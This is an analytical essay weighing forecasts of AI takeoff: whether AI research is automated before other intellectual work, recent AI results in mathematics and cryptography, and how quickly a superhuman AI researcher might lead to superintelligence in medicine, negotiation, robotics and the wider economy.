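The length of takeoff may also depend on when it starts. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply through taste alone than the old model did, about twice the share among all simulations. Some settings both make the coder arrive earlier and speed up what follows. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link between an early coder and a fast takeoff is real. He thinks takeoff could be extremely fast if the coder arrives late, because companies will have accumulated far more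 chips by then.

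## Whether AI research is automated before other intellectual work

The forecasts date the start of takeoff to when AI takes over AI research, and they assume that people will still be doing most other intellectual work then. The milestone definitions don't establish whether this is true, so the assumption needs separate evidence.

### Reasons to expect AI research to go early

Kokotajlo and Lifland give three reasons why AI research would be automated before other intellectual work. AI companies have an incentive to automate their own research first, they have easy access to data about it, and it relies on cognitive skills. They add that coding has so far been one of the jobs most susceptible to automation.

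Aschenbrenner makes the case at greater length in Situational Awareness. He argues that AI doesn't have to automate everything, "just AI research", in reply to skeptics, who often point to work that will be hard to automate, such as robotics or laboratory biology. He says that researchers at the leading companies can do their whole job on a computer, and he calls the job "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things".

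AI research might be automated before laboratory biology because AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer. But accountants, translators and many lawyers do too, so this is not a reason to expect AI research to be automated before their work.

Calling the job straightforward is the least convincing part. Aschenbrenner's examples, such as residual connections, look simple in hindsight. Adding them takes one line of code, but somebody first had to pick that line out from thousands of other one-line changes that achieve nothing. AI experts don't seem to find their job so simple, since surveys of them place AI researchers among the last workers AI will replace. (They may be flattering themselves.)

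The argument from incentives is more persuasive. An AI company that automates its research gets its next model sooner, and that model can speed up the research again, whereas automating its accounting saves some salaries. Deploying AI is also easier in research. An AI company can use a new model internally almost as soon as it finishes training, while a bank might spend a year on legal review, security checks and connecting the model to old software. Aschenbrenner points out that a company only needs to teach and onboard one AI researcher, which it can then copy. It could copy an AI accountant too, but each employer keeps its books a little differently and would have to repeat some of the teaching.

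A similar argument is that AI companies can get data on AI research more easily than data on other intellectual work. A company can record how its own researchers work, including the experiments they abandon and their arguments about what to try next. To learn how insurance underwriters work, it would need records from insurers. Data on AI research isn't more plentiful, though, because far more people do ordinary office work than AI research.

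The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that coding agents had become far more useful and popular, and that progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than the forecasters expected. But heavy use shows that AI helps with a job, not that it can take it over. Programmers may also use AI more than lawyers do partly because they can check its code by running it.

### The argument from economic value

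In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research. They also think most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, both before and after that point.

Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of past growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that R&D paid for by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, grew by about 0.8% a year. Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 1.9%. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public R&D together contributed about 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth in labor productivity.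 About half of that growth came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings.

They also estimate that 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. Doubling all labor would therefore raise output by about 52%, and doubling R&D by about 9%. Even if R&D caused all the growth in total factor productivity, an assumption they consider unsupported, doubling R&D would raise output by only about 23%. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on other labor as on research labor, so they expect AI companies to earn most of their money outside research.

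Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most of AI's value may well come from elsewhere eventually, but that research will still unlock huge capabilities in a short time. The two positions are compatible, because a company could use 95% of its chips to serve customers and automate its own research with the other 5%, the share that the definition of the automated coder (AC) allows. The growth figures also cover all kinds of R&D, and AI research is unusual among them because its discoveries can improve the AI that does the research.

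The economic argument slightly weakens the case from incentives. Erdil and Barnett note that most of the benefit of R&D goes to people outside the company that pays for it, which gives companies less reason to automate it. AI companies have this problem too when rivals copy their methods. But they keep many methods secret, and a lead of a few months may be very valuable to them.

### Whether partial automation speeds up research

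Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI research is a special case in which automation feeds on itself. They forecast that a software intelligence explosion would end quickly, drawing on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. An elasticity that low between research labor and experiment compute would be enough to stop the explosion. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. But they find it telling that specialized code libraries, and later AI tools, had already automated much of the programming in research with only marginal benefits.

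Later evidence from one company, Anthropic, counts against that observation. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

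The size of the effect is much less certain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Even a factor of 1.4 would be more than a marginal benefit, but it would be far from an explosion, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right that compute will become the limit later.

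### How broad a researcher's job is

Erdil and Barnett's most direct argument about order is that research requires more than abstract reasoning. If it mainly required having ideas, analyzing data, writing code and doing mathematics, it would suit today's reasoning models very well, and AI might automate science before everything else. In their Epoch AI essay, they examine 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, taken from O\*NET, an American survey of occupations. They judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone, a category that includes writing reports, coding and proving theorems. Of the five most important tasks, they put only one, standardizing drug doses and procedures, in that category.

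Erdil and Barnett then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. Much of the work involved handling physical things or carrying out long, complicated projects. To take over such jobs completely, AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with people, keep a project going for months and run physical experiments. They think that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have automated a broad range of more routine jobs.

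Medical scientists are an odd stand-in for AI researchers, because several of the tasks that failed the test involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory equipment, which AI researchers don't handle. Aschenbrenner uses biology as an example of research that might be hard to automate, so he and his critics largely agree about medical scientists.

But one of the most important tasks on the list is planning and directing studies, which AI researchers do all the time and which Erdil and Barnett also judged to need more than abstract reasoning. Even if we ignore the laboratory work, the argument still implies that an AI researcher needs judgment, persistence and an ability to work with colleagues. Many office jobs need persistence and cooperation too, but they seldom require deciding which unsolved problem is worth six months of work. If those jobs need only some of the researcher's skills,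 AI should be able to do them first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires a broad set of abilities that would transfer to other fields. They still expect companies to automate it early, for the reasons they gave about incentives, data and cognitive work. Their answer is reasonable if companies can teach AIs the missing skills with more effort, but it is weaker if the difficulty lies in long projects with vague goals, which more money and internal records may not solve quickly.

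### What it means for ordinary work to come first

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as automating ordinary work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said that by a "drop-in remote worker" he meant an AI that can do everything people can do remotely. People can do AI research remotely, so such an AI could do it too. General labor can be automated before AI research only if the term means a large number of common jobs, which is mostly how Erdil's essay with Barnett uses it.

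Their examples of common jobs are retail workers, real estate agents and IT professionals. The first two often have to work in person, so they are hard to compare with a researcher who works entirely on a computer. IT support is a better comparison. It requires less originality than AI research, but IT workers deal with many unclear requests, unusual equipment and colleagues who misdescribe their problems.

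Forecasters can also use "automated" to mean either that AI can do a job or that it has replaced the people who do it. Suppose AI becomes able to do bookkeeping in January and AI research in July. By August, an AI company might have handed its research over to AI while thousands of other firms were still testing AI bookkeepers. AI research would then have been automated first in the sense of replacing people, even though AI could do bookkeeping six months earlier.

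The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what AI is able to do. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), for example, only has to be able to do nearly all remote jobs, whether or not employers let it. Erdil and Barnett's forecast is about jobs actually lost to automation. They predict that disruptive waves of automation will change labor markets and public opinion over several years or decades before AI transforms research. So even if they are right that AI will learn routine office work before AI research, most people might not notice until after a takeoff had begun.

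### The cheap remote worker in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a general AI office worker arrives before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the July 2027 chapter, "The Cheap Remote Worker", OpenBrain publicly releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of its superhuman coder. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much to run as the full model but is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Startups promise to disrupt almost every white-collar profession, and companies nearly stop hiring new programmers. The SAR follows in August or September.

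The sequence thus contains two remote workers. A cheap and fairly capable one comes before AI takes over research, and the "superhuman remote worker" of the summary version comes afterwards. This is closer to Erdil and Barnett's order than the usual list of four milestones suggests.

The larger disagreement is over how much time passes between the cheap remote worker and the AI researcher. In *AI 2027*, the gap is only a month or two, and most employers have hardly begun to reorganize when the AI researcher arrives. Erdil and Barnett expect ordinary automation to have displaced large numbers of workers by then. If the cheap remote worker arrived in 2027 and the AI researcher in 2032, events would fit their account much better, even though the order would be the same as in *AI 2027*.

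More recent forecasts also leave little time between the automation of AI research and that of other intellectual work. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave between a 35% and a 65% chance that TED-AI, which they say could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. If the SAR also arrives in 2027, as they expect, outsiders may find it hard to tell which came first. An SAR in 2027 without large waves of job losses beforehand would be strong evidence against Erdil and Barnett's prediction.

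### Mathematics moves ahead

The AI Futures Project's milestones leave out mathematics, where AI produced some of its most striking results of 2026. L Rudolf L had anticipated something similar in a scenario where scientists hand over most theoretical work to AI by 2027.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a fairly simple method in which an AI writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a checker tests whether every step follows. If the check fails, the AI tries again. The best version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. A basic version that only alternated between writing and checking solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

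In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers called the solutions extraordinarily impressive. He had not necessarily expected to see one of the problems solved in his lifetime. But he still didn't think AI was better than all people at every aspect of mathematics. If it were, he thought, it would be producing far more results, given its speed.

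Eight weeks later, on October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyzed them a few days afterwards in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

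*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's internal Claude models. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix, although one can compute the similar-looking determinant. Both proofs came with versions for Lean. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

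These successes don't mean that AI can solve open problems on demand. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies seldom report the problems their systems failed to solve. They gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, and allowed each system $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the others solved none. OpenAI's October release does report how many problems its model attempted. Of about 4,000, the model made some progress on 9% and fully solved about 6%.

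No person had solved any of those problems, so a low success rate doesn't show that AI is worse at mathematics than people are. But it does show why a famous proof is a poor measure of automation. Mathematicians also decide which questions are interesting, build theories and explain them to one another. In these tests, people had already stated the problems precisely, so the AI was roughly in the position of a programmer who receives a clear specification.

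Better mathematics doesn't automatically speed up AI research either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's new results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the theoretical gain is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, still expects some practical value once people understand the new ideas or have AI do that work too.

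### Whether the coder had arrived

When the October results came out, the forecasters still put their first milestone, the AC, in the future. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their median dates for it were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. None of them gave much more than a 10% chance that it would arrive before the end of 2026. They moved their forecasts earlier in November. But according to OpenAI's figures for that autumn, its agents still failed three-quarters of tasks that involved writing code to serve finished models, so it is hard to believe that the AC had already arrived.

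AI therefore seems to have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics before it could replace a company's programmers. This is less of a reversal than it appears, because the two achievements must meet very different standards. A system could settle the Riemann hypothesis with a single proof, even if it failed at a thousand other problems, whereas an AC has to handle nearly everything its company's programmers do, including work that is unusually hard for it.

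It is fairer to compare the best mathematical results with the best software, and the two fields then look more alike. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt had already found AI completing months of work on easily checked software projects. In his Redwood Research post, he thought it plausible that the time horizon for such projects was well over 100 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than just 20 times.

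### Checkable work and coding

These results support the view that AI advances fastest on checkable work more than the view that it must master coding first. All five kinds of work in the table are done on a computer, but AI has done much better at some than at others.

| Work | How people or programs can check it | AI's record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large software projects with clear goals | Automatic tests | Months of useful work with little guidance |
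| Open mathematical problems | Lean or expert readers | Hundreds of results, including famous proofs |
| Analyzing a cryptographic scheme | Calculations and trial attacks | An attack on a candidate US standard |
| Everyday programming at an AI company | Partly tests, partly human judgment | Much shorter time horizons than on easily checked projects |
| Choosing a research direction | Costly experiments, over months | People still set the priorities |

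The commercial incentive to prove theorems is much weaker than the incentive to automate programming, yet AI went further in mathematics than most people expected. This may be partly because attempts are cheap. If OpenAI's failed attempts cost as much as its successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost very roughly $400,000 to $4 million. A leading AI company can spend that for prestige or to test its models, without expecting to recoup the money from any theorem. Incentives still matter, but a weak one may be enough when each attempt costs little and a checker can identify the successes.

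The results don't support another possible explanation, that AI simply searches for counterexamples, which are often easy to verify once found. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

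Mathematics doesn't completely separate checking from coding, because a Lean proof is itself a kind of program, and practice at programming may have helped AI learn to write proofs. Checking isn't fully automatic either. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that these proofs are valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the argument. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which suggests that expert readers can also provide useful checks, though more slowly.

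Cryptography offers similar evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find a method that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that originally took 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would now take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Experts can check an attack like this by calculating how much work it saves and trying it on smaller versions of the scheme.

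*AI 2027* also predicted that hacking would matter early. In its late 2025 chapter, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it good at hacking, and by early 2027 in the scenario, AI's cyber abilities are a serious security problem. The attack on HAWK only partly supports this, because finding a weakness in a published scheme is closer to mathematics than to breaking into a company's servers. But an intruder also gets quick feedback, such as learning immediately whether a password works. Hacking could therefore advance along with coding without being a separate step on the way to AI research.

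If AI mostly learns easily checked tasks first, there is no clear reason to expect AI research as a whole to be automated before or after all other intellectual work. Small experiments can be scored quickly but big research decisions can't, and office work varies just as much. Software can check whether accounts balance, but a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a contract was well written, and a manager may never know whether she hired the best candidate.

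Incentives could then determine which of the harder jobs AI learns next. An AI company has to build tests and practice environments for work that lacks them, and it gains most from building them for its own research. That would favor automating AI research before much of law and management, as the forecasters expect. It gives less reason to expect AI research to be automated before bookkeeping or routine IT support, which are easier to check and which many customers would pay to automate.

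## From superhuman AI research to superiority in every field

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) may know little about medicine, law or war, but the forecasts predict that it or its successors will surpass people in those fields soon afterwards. The skills that make it good at research, such as planning, testing guesses and noticing its own mistakes, may transfer directly to other work. Or it may use its research skill to build an AI that is good at everything else. For example, an SIAR could design the training for an excellent medical diagnostician even if it were bad at diagnosing patients itself.

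Direct transfer depends on how general the AI's abilities already are, while building a better AI requires something to train it on and a way to tell whether the training worked.

### The estimate for the last step

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on both routes. They expect much of an AI's research skill to carry over to other fields, "especially if trained in environments designed for teaching general skills". They therefore guess that going from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to an AI that is superior at every cognitive task takes about half as much improvement as going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an SIAR. This guess is not based on any measurement of transfer.

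Breadth accounts for less than half of the last step. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must also be better at AI research than an SIAR, because its threshold is based on the median researcher in the whole field, who is worse than the median researcher at a leading company. If the best researcher is 5 times as good as the company's median researcher and 17 times as good as the field's, an SIAR must be 25 times (5 squared) as good as the best researcher, and an ASI about 290 times (17 squared). Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this further improvement in AI research takes a bit less than one SAR-to-SIAR jump, which brings the total for the last step, including breadth, to 1.25 jumps.

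They then raised the total to 1.5 because, they said, r (the strength with which AI research speeds itself up) would be increasing. But an increasing r would be a reason to lower the total. They presumably meant that r would fall, as they expect elsewhere in the same document.

Their rule for diminishing returns converts these jumps into human-only years, the time researchers would need without AI. With every input at its median, the rule gives about 80 years. The simulation's median is 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

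The range is so wide because the rule compounds two uncertain guesses. One is the number of jumps, which they put between 0.3 and 7.5. The other is how long people would need to get from an AI that equals the company's median researcher to an SAR, which they put between 1 and 25 years. Applying the rule to the middle and the ends of both ranges gives these human-only years for the last step:

| Median researcher to SAR | 0.3 jumps | 1.5 jumps | 7.5 jumps |
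|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 5 years | 9 | 80 | 15,000 |
| 25 years | 480 | 18,000 | 62 billion |

The top of the range is 400,000 times its bottom, so it gives hardly any information about how long the step would take. In calendar time, the median is about two months, but the 80% range runs from four days to more than a century, so almost any outcome would be consistent with the forecast. The 95-year figure is best read as the middle of a very wide guess, and the racing branch of *AI 2027* requires a value near or below that.

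The guess about breadth has only a modest effect on the median. If breadth took two jumps instead of half a jump, the last step would need about 350 years of human-only research instead of 80. But by then AI would be making research 250 to 2,000 times faster, so the step would take seven months instead of seven weeks.

It matters much more whether faster research can supply the missing skills at all. Dividing human-only years by 2,000 is reasonable for work that AI can speed up, such as designing algorithms. But if an AI has to watch patients for five years to learn something, learning it will take five years however fast the AI thinks.

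The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 doesn't settle this either, because it converts research ability to general ability in a way its makers describe as very rough. In the model, an AI reaches the level of top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) when its research taste exceeds the SAR's by a chosen number of median-to-best jumps. The model has no separate calculation for medicine or law, so it can't show that either field would hold AI back.

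### Practice outside the data center

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He thinks an AI that improved itself in isolation would keep improving on its tests without becoming much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

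Reed starts from the observation that AI gets good at what it can practice. Programmers leave behind their code, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. Most other work leaves behind only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He suggests imagining how well AI would code today if companies had the same talent and computing power but the internet had never existed. He thinks AI companies are in that position for most jobs.

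Reed argues that even if automated researchers find ways for AI to learn from far less data, this won't help where there is no relevant data at all. He doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody, often including the customers themselves, knows how much customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale.

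He also does not accept that the AI could simply leave the data center and learn on the job. He argues that to design an excellent method for this, its makers would need a varied set of real problems to test it on.

Reed goes too far in treating the relevant data as nonexistent. Courts publish judgments, doctors publish case reports, and companies keep years of email, though an AI company may have trouble getting the email. His answer about learning on the job is also weaker than the rest. Some people learn tax law even though natural selection never favored skill at it. Reed would point out that humans evolved under a very varied set of other problems, but an AI company can also train its models on games, mathematics, code and its customers' requests.

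He also cites the company Mechanize's account of how it builds training environments, in which one engineer spends a week fixing one failure observed in a leading model. This suggests that current training doesn't generalize very well. But automated coders would make this kind of labor abundant. Ten thousand such fixes would take one engineer about 200 years, while the 200,000 copies of the automated coder in *AI 2027* could write them within days. So Reed's objection applies only to skills for which nobody can build a good environment without going out into the world.

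Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated the same question in April 2025, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, which limits how fast it can improve. He also thinks people are reluctant to let AI learn on them when mistakes are serious. Cotra replied that training on games, code and simulations might greatly reduce the need for real experience. In her example, an AI that has practiced ten million rounds of video games might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million.

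She thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to notice its own errors and to learn from little data. If she is right, automated researchers could work on these two problems, which are part of AI research, and wouldn't have to master each profession separately. Kokotajlo similarly thinks the most plausible limits of current AI are data efficiency and learning on the job, and he expects advances on both soon after AI starts to speed up research dramatically.

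Narayanan said it would count strongly against his position if a company developed a practical skill mostly in the laboratory, such as driving a car or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. But outsiders would have trouble recognizing such a success because, as Cotra pointed out, testing for transfer requires knowing what the AI trained on, and companies don't disclose that. A superb legal assistant might be evidence of transfer, or its makers might have trained it on files bought from many law firms.

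### Learning medicine and learning to negotiate

An SIAR might design a better training algorithm by trying thousands of variations on small models, getting a score for each within hours, and keeping the best. It would then have to produce an AI that is far better than any doctor.

The SIAR can learn a good deal of medicine in much the same way. Much medical knowledge is already written down in textbooks and research papers, and hospitals have records of old cases with known outcomes. The SIAR can show a model a patient's record up to the third day and ask it to predict the diagnosis that doctors confirmed on the tenth.

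Records can be misleading, though. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could use signs that doctors had spotted the problem. A brilliant AI researcher would be more likely to catch this mistake, but it couldn't catch every such mistake from the records alone.

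Some of what good doctors and nurses know never gets into the records. An experienced nurse may call for help because a patient looks wrong, but write down only the blood pressure. To learn what she notices, an AI would need to watch many patients, probably through cameras, and hospitals would have to allow it.

Other knowledge doesn't exist yet. To find out whether a new drug reduces deaths over five years, somebody has to give it to patients and wait. An AI with a multiplier of 2,000 could do 10,000 human years' worth of software research in that time, but it could shorten the wait only by finding an early sign that reliably predicts survival, or by building a simulation that doctors and regulators trust.

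However, an ASI only has to be better than human doctors, and they don't know the results of unfinished trials either. Slow trials would therefore delay new cures much more than they would delay AI becoming better than doctors at practicing medicine. Slow experiments are a strong objection to forecasts of rapid scientific progress, but a weaker one to forecasts of an early date for the last milestone.

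Negotiation usually gives faster feedback than medicine, but it leaves worse records, because each side hides how far it is willing to go and the decisive conversation may go unrecorded. An SIAR could make copies of a model bargain with each other millions of times. The copies would get very good at bargaining with each other, but they might still misjudge a union leader who would accept a financial loss to save face.

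The AI has to deal with union leaders to learn about them, but it may not need long. Someone who negotiates once a week for 40 years takes part in about 2,000 negotiations, and 10,000 copies of the AI could exceed that in a day if they shared what they learned. Kokotajlo suggests that learning from many deployed agents at once might make up for learning inefficiently from each example. Reed would then be partly right, because the practice would come from deployment, but it could take only weeks if enough people were willing to negotiate with an AI.

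The revised definitions of TED-AI and ASI allow for such practice, since they cover only remote jobs and give the AI three months to prepare. An AI that needed two months of real negotiations would still qualify. Reed's argument weakens the case for a short gap before ASI only if many remote jobs require more than three months of practice.

Narayanan raised a different problem, which is that success at some skills depends on how good rivals are. He doubted that an AI could be good at running companies in general, since competitors could use the same AI and cancel out any advantage. Two equally brilliant negotiators may likewise settle on an even compromise. But this limits what an AI gains from its skill rather than the skill itself, and the AI would still beat a person who negotiated without AI help.

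### From data centers to robots and armies

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expects superintelligence to take over the remaining cognitive work and then solve robotics, which he regards as mainly a problem of algorithms, not hardware. AI would at first direct human workers in factories, and robots would soon replace those workers.

He thinks robots and automated scientists together could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The economy might grow by 30% a year or more. At 30% it would double in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%. The technology would also bring military power, although he thinks even an early superintelligence without robots might disable an enemy's forces by hacking them.

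Each of these steps requires more than the one before. An AI can take over remote work from inside a data center if its skills transfer. It can practice controlling robots in simulation, which should work better than simulating customers because physics is better understood. But the robots have to be built in factories, which need land, electricity and machine tools. Even an SIAR far better than any human engineer at designing such a factory could still have to wait for it to be built.

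Aschenbrenner accepts that society will slow parts of this down. Rules may require lawyers and doctors to be human even when AI is much better, and people will resist the rapid spread of robot factories. He expects the explosion wherever governments remove such barriers. He suggests that competition may force them to do so for military production, in which case AI could transform armies before hospitals.

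### Superior ability and its effects

AI may be able to do everything better than people long before that ability changes the economy, and people easily confuse forecasts of the two. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Both questions were nominally about what machines could do, so the 69-year gap more likely reflects confusion than a forecast of slow adoption, but it shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers.

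Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They think there is a speed limit at each of four stages: inventing new methods, developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. One of their historical comparisons is the electrification of factories, which brought its full gains only decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors.

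*AI as Normal Technology* rejects fast takeoff and considers superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. Most of its evidence about factories and hospitals concerns how slowly organizations change, which doesn't bear on either claim. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates the thesis, argues that society can shape AI's effects at the deployment stage even if AI starts to improve itself. That could be true even if every milestone arrived on the dates in *AI 2027*.

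By late 2026 the position had moved closer to the forecasters' on capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they still expect human and organizational change to determine the pace. In drug development, for example, they think AI may well speed up discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They also ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could make the trials faster.

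Kapoor and colleagues also dispute how close AI is to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their open-ended tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This is evidence about how far away the SAR is, but only indirect evidence about the last step, because an AI that closed the gap in research would have learned to do at least one kind of open-ended work.

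*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to their historical comparisons on the grounds that AI is less like the personal computer than like social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. It also argues that even a slow transformation could be unlike any earlier one. The comparison with smartphones is fair for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, but less convincing for an AI that prescribes drugs, because a hospital has to change its procedures and legal responsibilities as well as its software.

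Slow adoption affects the order of the milestones only if AI has to learn from being used. If it doesn't, a company could have an ASI in its data center while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy last year's model, and the gap between SIAR and ASI would be as short as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. But if Reed and Narayanan are right that much of the learning happens on the job, every employer that delays adoption also slows that learning. At least some ordinary automation would then have to come before ASI, whereas in *AI 2027* it has barely begun when ASI arrives.

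### A century of technology in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will drive rapid progress across technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it, grows much faster. Each year, companies have been getting about ten times more work out of each chip and have had about 2.5 times as much computing power to run AI on. Together, these increase the available AI labor about 25-fold a year.

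Suppose AI research effort has just caught up with human effort, so that each counts as 1 and the total is 2. A year later AI contributes 25, and the total is about 26, a thirteenfold increase. Human effort growing at 4% a year would take more than 60 years to increase that much. Forethought concludes that a century of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

These figures measure effort rather than progress. Thirteen times as many particle physicists wouldn't make thirteen times as many discoveries if they had to share one accelerator. Forethought agrees that fields with slow or expensive experiments, including particle physics and drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. It also expects some of the trends behind the 25-fold growth to slow over the following decade. But the conclusion allows for these limits because it requires progress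 to become only about ten times faster, while effort grows by much more.

Forethought's tenfold acceleration is far below the 2,000-fold multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland give for AI software at the arrival of ASI. The figures are compatible because an AI can test a new algorithm in hours, whereas a new alloy or vaccine has to go through a laboratory and then a factory. Even on Forethought's optimistic view, the effects of superintelligence would take years to spread through technology, although superintelligence itself might arrive within months of research being automated.

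Progress at ten times the speed would still be very disruptive. Forethought notes that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that pace. Governments and courts wouldn't speed up to match. Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow institutions to give people time to adapt, but that slowness could also leave the institutions unable to respond.

In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra suggested that the average pace of adoption might be the wrong thing to watch. The last job to be automated will be in the most cautious and heavily regulated industry, but the first dangerous use of a powerful AI could come from whoever is least constrained by regulation, even if hospitals, law firms and others haven't adopted the technology.
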